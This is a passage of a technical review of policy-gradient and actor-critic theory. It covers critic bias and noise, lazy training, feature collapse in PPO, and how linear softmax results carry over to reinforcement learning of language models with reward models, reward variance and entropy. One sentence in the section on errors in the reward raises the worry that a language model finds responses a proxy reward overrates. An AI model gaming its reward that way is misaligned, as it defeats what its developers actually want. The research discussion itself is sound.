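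*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 33,000 experiments on components of actor-critic methods. The task, simulated using data from a drinking-water plant, was a bandit with continuous actions in which the agent chose three settings for a pump controller. A neural-network critic predicted the reward of each action. Most of the algorithms used this prediction instead of the observed reward to update the policy, so errors in the critic biased the gradient.

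Widening the critic's two hidden layers from 64 to 256 units reduced the variation between runs for every type of policy and across the range of learning rates. Relying less on the critic also helped. The best mixture gave 90% of the weight to the observed reward and 10% to the critic's prediction.

The larger critic probably helped because lack of capacity was a greater problem here than the overfitting that small critics are meant to avoid. Overfitting was possible, since the larger network has about 67,000 weights, compared with about 4,500 for the smaller one, and the agent saw only 5,000 rewards. But the rewards contained little noise, with a variance of 0.0001, and critic training stopped once the average squared error on a batch fell below 0.001. Training therefore usually stopped while noise was still a small part of the error. Shah and colleagues left tests on tasks with many states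 to future work.

### Bias and noise on the same policy

Wei, Pu and colleagues applied several estimators to the same frozen policy to avoid comparing different policies. They used Pendulum and HalfCheetah with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps, and gave the reward only at the end of each episode. Their reference gradient came from about two million trajectories and used no critic, so a critic's bias could not affect it. The gradients computed from the two halves of the reference data had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986.

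They compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic and here uses the average return of 16 trajectories from the same starting state as its baseline. On HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates always had lower alignment than GRPO's, and they had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavier bootstrapping reduced alignment by a larger amount as training progressed. The critic therefore usually reduced noise but added bias, as theory predicts.

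GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes. With no bias and a noise scale of 4,032, the formula gives these cosines:

| Trajectories per update | Expected cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 |

The formula's predictions were close to the measured values, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. Training results followed the same pattern. PPO usually led with small batches, where noise matters most, but GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch sizes.

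### Comparison with the small models

| Prediction from small models or simple theory | Evidence from neural agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A critic that bootstraps can fit its targets and still miss the true values | Ilyas and colleagues: good fit to targets, about 50% error on returns | Confirmed, though the changing policy may have added to the error |
| A more accurate value baseline usually lowers variance | Ilyas and colleagues: true value better than value network, value network better than zero | Confirmed on two tasks |
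| Bootstrapping reduces noise but adds bias | Wei, Pu and colleagues: lower alignment always, lower noise in most comparisons | Mostly confirmed on HalfCheetah |
| Less gradient noise permits larger steps | Ilyas and colleagues: better estimates can need lower learning rates | Contradicted, but for optimisers that the bound does not cover |
| A small critic is more reliable when data are scarce | Shah and colleagues: larger critics reduced variation between runs | Contradicted in one bandit with little reward noise |
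| A good action-dependent baseline removes variance that a state-dependent one leaves | Tucker and colleagues: no reduction on common tasks | Contradicted for learned baselines |
| A value baseline can be noisier than no baseline | Ilyas and colleagues: no such reversal | Not properly tested, because zero was a poor baseline |
| Baselines with equal variance can lead to different policies | None of these studies matched the variances | Never tested |

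### Causes that remain entangled

The experiments by Marchesini and Amato and by Wang and colleagues can show that a better critic helped, but they cannot separate the effects of changes in noise and bias from each other or from the feedback caused by the different data that the new policies collected.

The decline in gradient quality that Ilyas and colleagues observed also has several possible causes. As an agent improves, its episodes get longer, and its true gradient may shrink. A Gaussian policy's scores grow as the policy becomes more certain, and the critic may fall behind the changing policy. The network's internal representation can also collapse, which cosine similarity would not show. These tend to change together during training, so plotting gradient quality against training time cannot separate their effects.

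Freezing the policy removes the feedback but limits the conclusion to a single update. Wei, Pu and colleagues caution that their analysis does not guarantee performance over many updates, during which PPO and GRPO may follow different paths. The measurements also require many trajectories. A reference gradient for one HalfCheetah checkpoint took about 41% as many as the whole training run that produced the checkpoint.

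An experimenter could test the equal-variance prediction in a deep network by branching two runs from one checkpoint, but would have to re-estimate the minimum-variance baseline after every update in both runs.

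## What changes when a network learns its own features

Results for linear softmax policies can apply to a deep network if its features barely change during training, and theorists have used this to prove that some neural policy gradients converge. But networks that perform well tend to change their features considerably, which exposes them to failures that a linear policy cannot have.

### A network as a linear model

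Let f(s,a;w) be the score that a network with weights w gives to action a in state s, and let w₀ be its initial weights. The first-order expansion around w₀ is

f(s,a;w) ≈ f(s,a;w₀) + ∇f(s,a;w₀)·(w − w₀)

The first term on the right is a fixed starting score. The gradient in the second term depends on the state, the action and w₀, but not on the current weights, so it is a fixed feature vector φ₀(s,a), and w − w₀ takes the place of θ. A softmax over these approximate scores is a linear softmax policy with one feature per weight, plus the starting scores. For the neural CartPole policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, the linearised network has 4,610 features. These are non-linear functions of the state, so the network can represent far more policies than Santana's eight weights.

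The linear approximation gets worse as the weights move, but how far they must move depends on the scale of the network's output. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might output c(uv − 1)x, where x is the input and c is a fixed scale. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0. The features are the derivatives with respect to u and v, cvx and cux. If the correct output is x, gradient descent raises both weights equally until uv = 1 + 1/c. The linearised network stops when each weight reaches 1 + 1/(2c).

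| Scale c | Final weights of the network | Change in its features | Final weights of the linearised network | The real network's output at those weights (target: 1x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 1.5 | 1.25x |
| 10 | 1.049 | 4.9% | 1.05 | 1.025x |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 1.0025x |

When the scale is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the target, so the features hardly change and the linearised network matches the full network almost exactly.

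### Lazy training and width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for cases where a model stays close to its linearised version until training stops. For squared error, they showed that training is lazy if

(distance from the initial outputs to the targets) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

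is far below 1, with both derivatives taken at the initial weights. In the two-weight example with x = 1, this ratio is 1/(2c), so it falls from 0.5 to 0.005 as c rises from 1 to 100.

Width matters because of how people usually scale wide networks. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden units and divides the sum by √m. To change the network's output by 1, each unit needs to move by only about 1/√m, which is a thousandth when there are a million units. If the network divides by m instead, each unit has to move by about 1 however many there are, and the features change. Standard random initialisation behaves like division by √m, so networks that start this way become lazy as all their layers get wider without limit.

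### The cost of keeping the initial features

In a linearised network, the inner product φ₀(x)·φ₀(x′) determines how much an update at one input changes the output at another. The random initial weights fix this inner product before the agent has seen any rewards, so training cannot change which states the network treats as similar. A network that learns features can learn to treat two states alike because the same action is best in both, or to separate two states that look alike but differ in value.

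Chizat and colleagues measured how lazy training affects error on new inputs in a 100-dimensional regression task, where a network with three hidden units generated the correct outputs. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples, varying the size of the initial weights. Larger initial weights made training lazier and increased the error, which levelled off at that of the linearised network. In a two-dimensional version, normal training moved the hidden units to the three correct directions, while lazy training hardly moved them, although both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly.

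They also trained two standard image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used versions with seven or eight times the usual number of channels per layer, and compared them with methods that use fixed features:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Designed features | – | 82.3% |
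| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Feature learning probably does not explain the whole gap of about 30 points between the linearised and standard networks. The linearised networks could not fit their training images, and Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent very slow in some directions. They cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. Random features did better still, so a linearised network is a poor guide to what a linear model can achieve with well-chosen features.

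### Guarantees for neural policy gradients

Neural actor-critic methods had lacked convergence proofs because temporal-difference learning can diverge with a non-linear critic, and because a neural critic is generally not compatible with its policy. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, overcame both obstacles by keeping the weights of very wide networks close to their initial values.

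Their policy is a softmax over the scores of a network with one hidden layer,

f(x;w) = (1/√m) Σ_r b_r max(0, w_r·x)

where x describes the state and action together and has length 1. Each b_r is a fixed random sign, and training adjusts only the vectors w_r. The feature for unit r is b_r x/√m if w_r·x is positive and zero otherwise, so it changes only when the unit switches on or off. After each update, the algorithm moves the weights back to within a distance R of their initial values if they have strayed further.

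This limit constrains the features of a wide network much more than those of a narrow one. Suppose x has four components, so that w_r·x starts with a standard deviation of 0.5, R is 10, and the movement is spread evenly over the units. With 100 hidden units, each vector w_r can move by 1, enough to switch about 95% of the units for a given x. With a million units, each vector can move by only 0.01, enough to switch at most 1.6%. The wide network's features therefore stay close to their initial values.

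The critic has the same architecture as the policy and starts from the same weights. While both stay near those weights, they have almost the same features, so the critic is approximately compatible with the policy. Its temporal-difference updates are also close to those of a linear critic, which converge when the data come from a fixed policy. The bound on the critic's mean squared error falls roughly as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of hidden units, so making the bound ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many units.

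Wang, Cai and colleagues proved that the best policy the natural policy gradient finds in T updates is within order 1/√T of the optimum. The ordinary policy gradient has a weaker guarantee. It approaches a stationary point, which is nearly optimal only if the network can represent a function that depends on how much more often the optimal policy visits each state and action than the current policy does.

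The networks in these theorems are far wider than any in use. Up to constants, the proof requires a width of R¹⁰T⁶ for the natural policy gradient and R¹⁸T⁸ for the ordinary policy gradient, where T is the number of policy updates. For 100 updates, T⁶ is a trillion and T⁸ is 10 quadrillion. The number of critic steps per policy update must also grow at least in proportion to the width. Narrower networks may also converge, but the proof does not cover them.

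The theorems also assume that the random initial features can represent the action values of every policy with suitably bounded weights. This is a neural version of the linear theory's assumption that approximation error is small. The theorems therefore extend the theory of linear softmax policies to some neural networks, but they do not explain what an agent gains by learning features.

### Scaling between lazy training and feature learning

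*Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2026) analyses an actor and a critic that each have one hidden layer of N units and divide the layer's summed output by N^β, with β between 1/2 and 1. As N grows, the outputs approach a limit that does not depend on β. The difference from this limit includes a term of size N^(β−1) and another of size N^(1/2−β).

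The first is a bias, which shifts the outputs of every run in the same way. The second comes from the random initial weights, so runs that start from different weights give different results. This variance across runs is separate from gradient variance. Noise from the sampled states and actions contributes a smaller term, of order 1/√N.

| β | Size of the bias term, N = 10,000 | Size of the random term, N = 10,000 |
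|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

These factors multiply functions that do not depend on N, so they indicate how each term scales with N, not how large it is in a given problem. If the random term also counts as an error, the total error is smallest at β = 3/4, but differences between runs keep shrinking as β increases to 1.

Georgoudios and colleagues also proved that for every β below 1, the distribution of the weights stays at its initial value as N goes to infinity. In this limit, the actor and critic behave like linearised networks, and changes in the features enter only through the correction terms. When β is above 3/4, the movement of the weights is the only source in the equations for the leading bias term. The term that the analysis treats as bias is therefore the first sign of feature learning, and it need not be harmful.

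The experiments trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on a small forest-management problem, with 100 runs for each value of β. As β rose, the policies and rewards varied less between runs, and learning was fastest near β = 1. This agrees with the predicted trend, but the experiments used only one width, so they did not test the predicted powers of the width N. The problem has a finite number of states, so a tabular policy could have solved it, and faster learning near β = 1 does not show that the agent needed to learn features.

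### A neural critic in a 50-dimensional problem

*Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared neural and polynomial critics. Its largest simulated problem has 35 state variables and 15 action variables, all between 0 and 1. The reward for each action variable has two peaks, whose positions depend on the state and are typically around 0.23 and 0.77. The reward from each peak drops by half at a distance of 0.09.

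In each of 100 runs, the agent updated its critic six times, using 1,024 new transitions each time. These are the average discounted returns over 18 steps:

| Critic | Return |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.95 |
| Linear in the state and action variables | 1.60 |
| Quadratic | 1.58 |
| None (uniformly random actions) | 1.62 |

The standard errors are below 0.01, so chance does not explain the neural critic's lead, which probably comes from the limited forms of the other critics. To choose an action, the agent starts from a random one and takes 50 small steps along the critic's gradient with respect to the action, adding noise at each step. The linear critic's gradient is the same for every state and action, so it can push an action variable only towards 0 or 1, not towards a peak in between. The quadratic critic can have at most one interior peak per action variable, and that peak may fall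 in the dip between the two real peaks.

Both polynomial critics are linear critics because their features are fixed. A critic with tile coding would also be linear, and it could represent two peaks. The experiment therefore shows that these polynomial features were inadequate, but it does not separate the benefit of learning features from the benefit of having non-linear ones. Testing a network with frozen random hidden layers and a trained output layer could separate them. A score close to 1.95 would mean that non-linear features are enough, while a score close to 1.60 would mean that the benefit came from learning them.

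The experiment also does not test policy gradients, because the sampler has no policy parameters. All the agents choose actions by following the critic's gradient, so the shape of the critic matters much more than it would for a policy-gradient agent that used the critic only as a baseline.

Huang and colleagues also fitted critics to six logged datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, then used the same sampler to act in the simulator. On each dataset, the returns from the three critics were within 0.06 standard deviations of each other. On one Hopper dataset, the neural critic had the lowest prediction error, 0.34 against 0.41 for the quadratic critic, but the quadratic critic earned the highest return. All the policies scored 1.7 to 4.3 standard deviations below the average logged return, so these near-ties are weak evidence that simple critics are good enough for such tasks.

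### Collapse of the representation

A network that learns features can also lose them. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked the outputs of the last hidden layer in PPO agents, because the final layer computes the action probabilities from these outputs alone. Their main measure was feature rank, the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in those outputs over a batch of states. They trained agents on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per setting, and used two types of hidden unit for MuJoCo.

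The inputs to the units of the last hidden layer grew during training in every game and task. Feature rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of MuJoCo task and unit type. The agent's performance eventually collapsed in three games and three MuJoCo tasks. Making more passes over each batch of data caused performance to collapse sooner, but agents that made fewer passes also collapsed if they trained for long enough.

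After a collapse, most units in the last hidden layer are dead, meaning they give the same output for every state (zero, for ReLU units). The action probabilities then depend only on the final layer's biases, and the agent acts almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state.

Collapse and saturation both make the gradient vanish, but for different reasons. If each action has its own weight vector, the score is the state's feature vector times multipliers that depend on the action probabilities. Saturation brings these multipliers close to zero when the policy takes the action it nearly always takes, whereas collapse makes the feature vector zero. A linear softmax policy can saturate, but its features cannot collapse because training does not change them.

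Of the remedies Moalla and colleagues tried, the most consistent was a penalty on changes in the inputs to the hidden units between one policy and the next. It raised feature rank, reduced the number of dead units and prevented performance from collapsing in the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Because these changes occurred together, the experiment does not show which of them improved performance.

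They also had the actor and critic share hidden layers. This helped in Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, but harmed the agent in Gravitar, where they are rare. To test whether reward frequency was the cause, they randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there too. This comparison is more convincing than the one between games because it changes only the rewards.

The agents used fairly small networks without normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to a standard range. Collapse may be less common in networks with these layers.

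### Interference between states

Changing the policy in one state can also change it in others. In a linear softmax policy, a gradient step of size η that raises the score of action a in state s changes the score of action a′ in state s′ by

η φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′)

With one-hot features, an update in one state doesn't change the logits in any other state, while with tile coding it changes the same action's logit in proportion to the number of active cells the two states share. Shared features therefore cause interference even when they are fixed, but they also allow the agent to generalise.

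Moalla and colleagues used a small policy with fixed features to explain how interference between states makes clipping fail in PPO. Clipping only stops a state's own data from pushing its probability ratio past a limit, so data from other states can still do so. Suppose two states share a single feature, with value 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and both actions start with probability 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states, and the limit on the ratio is 1.2, so its probability should not exceed 0.6. The second state reaches 0.6 first, and its gradient becomes zero. But the first state's gradient keeps moving the shared weights in the same direction until the action's probability there is also 0.6. By then, the probability in the second state is 0.69 and the ratio is 1.38.

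For a neural policy, the corresponding change in score is approximately

η ∇f(s,a;w)·∇f(s′,a′;w)

where w is the current weights. With fixed features, an experimenter can calculate the overlap between any two states before training, and it stays the same. In a neural policy, the overlap is itself a product of training. The network may learn to separate states that need different actions, which reduces harmful interference. If its representation collapses, the opposite happens. When only one unit in the last hidden layer is still active, the feature vectors of all states lie along a single line, and an update in any state with a non-zero feature affects all the others that have one.

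Measurements from Phoenix fit this account. While the policy's feature rank was high, it had no clear relation to how far probability ratios went past the clipping limit. The violations became much larger when the rank was very low, roughly in single digits. Moalla and colleagues conclude that the two problems make each other worse near collapse, but do not claim that this happens throughout training. Large steps can also push ratios past the limit without collapse.

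### Losing the ability to keep learning

A network that has trained for a long time may learn new tasks less well than a fresh one, a problem known as loss of plasticity. To measure it, Moalla and colleagues copied the agent's networks at various points in training, trained each copy for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network, and recorded the remaining error. The error rose over time for both actor and critic, and sharply for the actor around the collapse in rank. This helps explain why the agents did not recover, since their networks could no longer make good use of the data they still received.

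If the agent fits a linear critic by least squares and the data determine a unique solution, the old weights can delay the fit to new targets but not change it. A linear softmax policy can get stuck through saturation, as some agents did in MountainCar after the experimenters swapped the actions. Its features are intact, so resetting the policy's weights restores its ability to learn. Resetting only the last layer of a network whose features have collapsed would not, because all the states would still have nearly the same features.

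The optimiser can contribute to the problem. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which may be out of date once the policy has changed. Resetting these averages after each new batch raised feature rank in the Atari games and sometimes improved performance, but it did not prevent collapse.

### Network size

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide computation between larger networks and more updates per step of experience. Their agents learn action values by bootstrapping. In small networks, larger batches quickly made the estimated action values less accurate, an effect they call TD-overfitting. Large networks did not have this problem and could use large batches effectively.

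The least-squares formula σ²d/n would suggest the opposite if d stood for network size and n for batch size. But the formula assumes fixed targets with independent noise, whereas a bootstrapped target depends on the network's own predictions, so changing the network's size changes both the targets and how well the network fits them. The finding agrees with the pump-control experiments, in which wider critics made training more consistent, although those critics predicted immediate rewards without bootstrapping. Neither result shows how large the policy network should be.

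The effect of width also depends on the scale of the output. Chizat and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, m, in the regression task with three correct directions. Wider networks became lazy and generalised poorly when they divided the output by √m, but the error on new data stayed close to zero in wide networks when they divided it by m.

Learning rates also have to change with width. In the analysis by Georgoudios and colleagues, the learning rate is proportional to N^(2β−2), where N is the number of hidden units. Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 therefore lowers the required learning rate by a factor of 100 at β = 1/2 and by a factor of 10 at β = 3/4, but leaves it unchanged at β = 1. Widening a network without changing its other settings may alter how much the features move as well as the network's capacity. Measuring how far the features move from their initial values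 at each width would help separate the two effects.

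## Linear softmax theory applied to language-model training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its earlier layers turn the text so far into a feature vector h. The last layer stores a weight vector u_v for each token v in the vocabulary, scores that token by the inner product u_v·h, and applies a softmax to the scores.

If training changed only the last layer, a language model would be a linear softmax policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. In much of this training, the reward arrives only after the response is complete, for example when a program checks the final answer to a maths problem. Theorists therefore often simplify further by treating the whole response as a single action and each prompt as a separate bandit.

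### Where the likeness ends

The two simplifications do not quite fit together. The log-probability of a response y is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t u_{y_t}·h_t − Σ_t log Z_t

where x is the prompt and Z_t is the softmax denominator at token t. The first sum is linear in the last layer's weights. But Z_t depends on the tokens already written, so the second sum differs between responses, whereas all the actions in a linear softmax bandit share one denominator. Even with frozen features, then, a language model is not a linear softmax policy over whole responses.

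In practice, reinforcement learning usually changes the features learned in pretraining rather than keeping them frozen. All prompts also share the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes the responses to others, an effect that a single-prompt bandit does not include.

### Errors in the reward

Shang and colleagues used the linear softmax bandit to study what happens when the reward is wrong. Developers rarely have the reward they want (the true reward), so they train on a proxy, such as a reward model that predicts human preferences. The usual worry is that the language model will find responses that the proxy overrates.

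With exact gradients and very small steps, the score of output y changes at the rate

Σ_z π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

where A(z) is the proxy reward of output z minus the policy's current average. Each output therefore pushes on the others in proportion to its own probability, its advantage, and the overlap of their features.

Some errors in the proxy reward do no harm. If an output's proxy reward is below the policy's starting average, the output's own contribution to the policy gradient lowers its score. The average never falls during training, so this contribution never starts to raise the score, and it hardly matters how much too low the proxy reward is. The exceptions are when the output is actually the best one or has features similar to those of highly rewarded outputs.

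Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, although the proof of this covers only short training runs. To keep the policy within a distance ε of the one that the true reward would produce, the proof requires the total initial probability of the misjudged outputs to be at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error, B the length of the longest feature vector and T the training time. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1 in a million at T = 1 and 1 in 24 billion at T = 2.

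An error in the proxy reward can even help if it lowers the reward of a mediocre output. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 0.1%, a mediocre output has reward 0.8 and probability 10%, and 899 bad outputs have reward −1 and probability 0.1% each. With one-hot features, the mediocre output's score at first rises 89 times as fast as the best output's, because it is 100 times as probable and has almost as large an advantage, so the best output's probability falls. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the best output's probability rises from the start.

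The main theorem covers this situation for orthonormal features, which make the policy equivalent to a tabular one. Let p be the initial probability of the best output. Under the true reward, the time needed to approach the best reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13). Under the proxy that penalises the mediocre output, it grows no faster than 1/p. The difference between the two times therefore grows without bound as p approaches 0. The ratio of the two bounds grows slowly, reaching 10 only when p is about 10⁻¹³ (ignoring constants), but p^(−14/13) is a lower bound, so the actual delay under the true reward can be much longer.

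Shang and colleagues proved that, when features overlap, a negative inner product between the feature vectors of the best and mediocre outputs lengthens the delay and may make it permanent. A positive inner product can remove the delay, but not always. In Example 4 of Lin and colleagues, the inner product is 16, and gradient ascent still got stuck on the middle action.

### Tests with reward models and partial credit

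Shang and colleagues note that this theory assumes linear softmax policies, exact gradients and a single input. Their simulations showed similar trends with sampled and exact gradients. Their experiments on language models dropped all three assumptions at once.

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. Shang and colleagues modified this measure so that a mistake doesn't count if every worse response still scores below the language model's average, because the theory predicts that such mistakes are usually harmless. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used a separate reward model as a proxy for the true reward.

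The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the standard accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as the theory suggests, did not consistently help.

The other experiment tested the stalling mechanism more directly. Shang and colleagues added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. A response that meets only one constraint counts as a mediocre output only under the first version. When the model started much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When its initial success rates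 on the two constraints were similar, both rewards tended to work.

Some unequal pairs were exceptions. The model learned both constraints quickly under partial credit, even when it failed under the all-or-nothing reward. Shared features could explain this, because practice on one constraint may also improve the other. An all-or-nothing reward also provides almost no learning signal if the model rarely meets both constraints.

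### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward can also slow training without misranking a single response. The policy gradient for one prompt is the average of (R − V)∇log π, where R is the reward and V its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖∇J‖ ≤ √Var[R] × √E[‖∇log π‖²]

For a linear softmax policy, the second factor is at most the greatest distance between two feature vectors. The gradient must therefore be small if all the responses the model is likely to write get nearly the same reward.

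Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a bound on training time. A small initial gradient is not enough to prove that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. They showed that the higher derivatives are small too, which prevents this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

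(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in reward variance makes the bound ten times as long. The theorem still assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it covers any differentiable network that chooses tokens with a softmax, and so does not need fixed features.

The other two theorems do need a tabular policy, because their proofs must also show that some rewards lead to fast learning, which is hard to prove for a non-concave objective. One states that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The other states that the best reward model depends on the initial policy.

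To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several rewards on a common scale. They again used a larger reward model as the true reward. They made five other reward models by varying how many of the training comparisons came from the language model's own responses. They also shrank the differences between the true rewards without changing their order.

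| Reward used in training | Reward variance at the start | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model, 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64% |
| Reward model, no own responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The reward model's accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in the true reward. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and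 could reverse.

These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which Razin, Wang and colleagues built to be accurate but have low variance, so they provide little evidence of how often accuracy is a misleading guide in practice. High variance is not enough either. In a further test with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased its own score the most, but that model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

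### Reward variance and gradient variance

Reward variance measures how much the rewards of the policy's own responses differ, and learning needs some of it. Gradient variance is a separate quantity that usually hinders learning. In the two-action bandit with equal probabilities, a baseline of 0.5 removes all the gradient variance but leaves the reward variance at 0.25.

Multiplying every reward by 0.1 makes the gradient estimate ten times smaller and its variance a hundred times smaller, so its noise relative to its size doesn't change. GRPO commonly divides each centred reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which should cancel the scaling. The bound of Razin, Wang and colleagues applies to an objective without that division, so it may overstate how much compressing the rewards slows GRPO.

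Gradient noise in language models comes partly from the length of responses. Given the text so far, a token's score vector ∇log π averages to zero. The cross terms between tokens therefore cancel on average, and the expected squared length of a response's score vector is the sum over its tokens:

E[‖Σ_t ∇log π_t‖²] = Σ_t E[‖∇log π_t‖²]

If tokens contribute equally, this quantity is 100 times as large for a 4,000-token response as for a 40-token one, although each response gets a single reward. The signal does not necessarily grow by the same factor. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah also rose with episode length when the reward came only at the end.

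Low reward variance adds a sampling problem when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, subtracting their mean leaves nothing to learn from. With eight responses per prompt, this happens less than 1% of the time if the model's success rate is 50%, but 66% of the time if it is 5% and 92% if it is 1%. The usable batch can therefore be far smaller than the number of responses sampled.

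### The fall of entropy in reasoning training

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning often become very certain of each token early in training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explained this with a calculation for a tabular softmax policy. The derivative of the entropy, H = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), with respect to the score z_a is −π(a)(log π(a) + H). Since the mean of log π is −H, a small change Δz in the scores changes the entropy by approximately

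ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz_a)

with the covariance taken over the policy's actions. Entropy falls if the scores of already probable actions rise the most. For a tabular policy with learning rate η, the policy gradient changes each score by ηπ(a)A(a), which gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

In the two-action bandit, entropy falls by about 0.036η per update when the better action has probability 0.9 and rises by the same amount when it has probability 0.1.

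The formula with Δz holds to first order for any softmax, including a neural one, if the states stay the same. The formula with advantages holds only for a tabular policy, because when actions share features, updating one action's score also changes the scores of others.

Cui and colleagues tested the tabular formula on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action and dividing its log-probability by its length. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, starting high and falling as training went on. This is fairly weak evidence for the formula, because many quantities start large and then shrink during training.

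Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the relationship between covariance and entropy change from step to step, treating individual tokens as actions. The rank correlations were generally small across five training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and language models are usually trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Feature overlap is another possible cause.

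Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to benchmark accuracy R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Cui and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each of 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. The curve implies a maximum accuracy of b − a, reached when entropy falls to zero. The curve is an empirical fit that does not follow from the covariance formula, and Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal.

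Later work found cases that do not fit the curve. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising. Across their training runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that models trained with a method that drove entropy almost to zero early on still scored 61% (3 billion parameters) and 71% (7 billion parameters) on the maths benchmark MATH500.

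Cui and colleagues also used the covariance formula to design a remedy, Clip-Cov, which drops the gradient from a few tokens with very high covariance. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.6% to 40.4% and that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 50.3%. These gains don't show that covariance is the right criterion, because Jin and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy on maths (44.9%, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov) by dropping the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one Clip-Cov run collapsed from 60.8% on MATH500 to 0.2% within 400 steps. Almost all its responses were failing by then, so there was little difference in reward to learn from.

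The small-scale experiments on committal updates, in which low baselines made entropy fall faster, may be a better guide to the direction of the effect. Jin and colleagues produced a similar effect by selecting tokens according to their advantages:

| Tokens used in training | Entropy | Average accuracy on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| All tokens | 0.018 | 45.0% |
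| Advantage zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% |

As in those experiments, reinforcing the policy's samples made it more deterministic, and penalising them kept it random. Neither restriction improved accuracy, so the small-scale result predicts how entropy changes but not what level of entropy is best.

### Reinforcement learning with very few parameters

Like the test beds in earlier sections, a pretrained language model can now learn from rewards with very few trainable parameters. The standard technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row.

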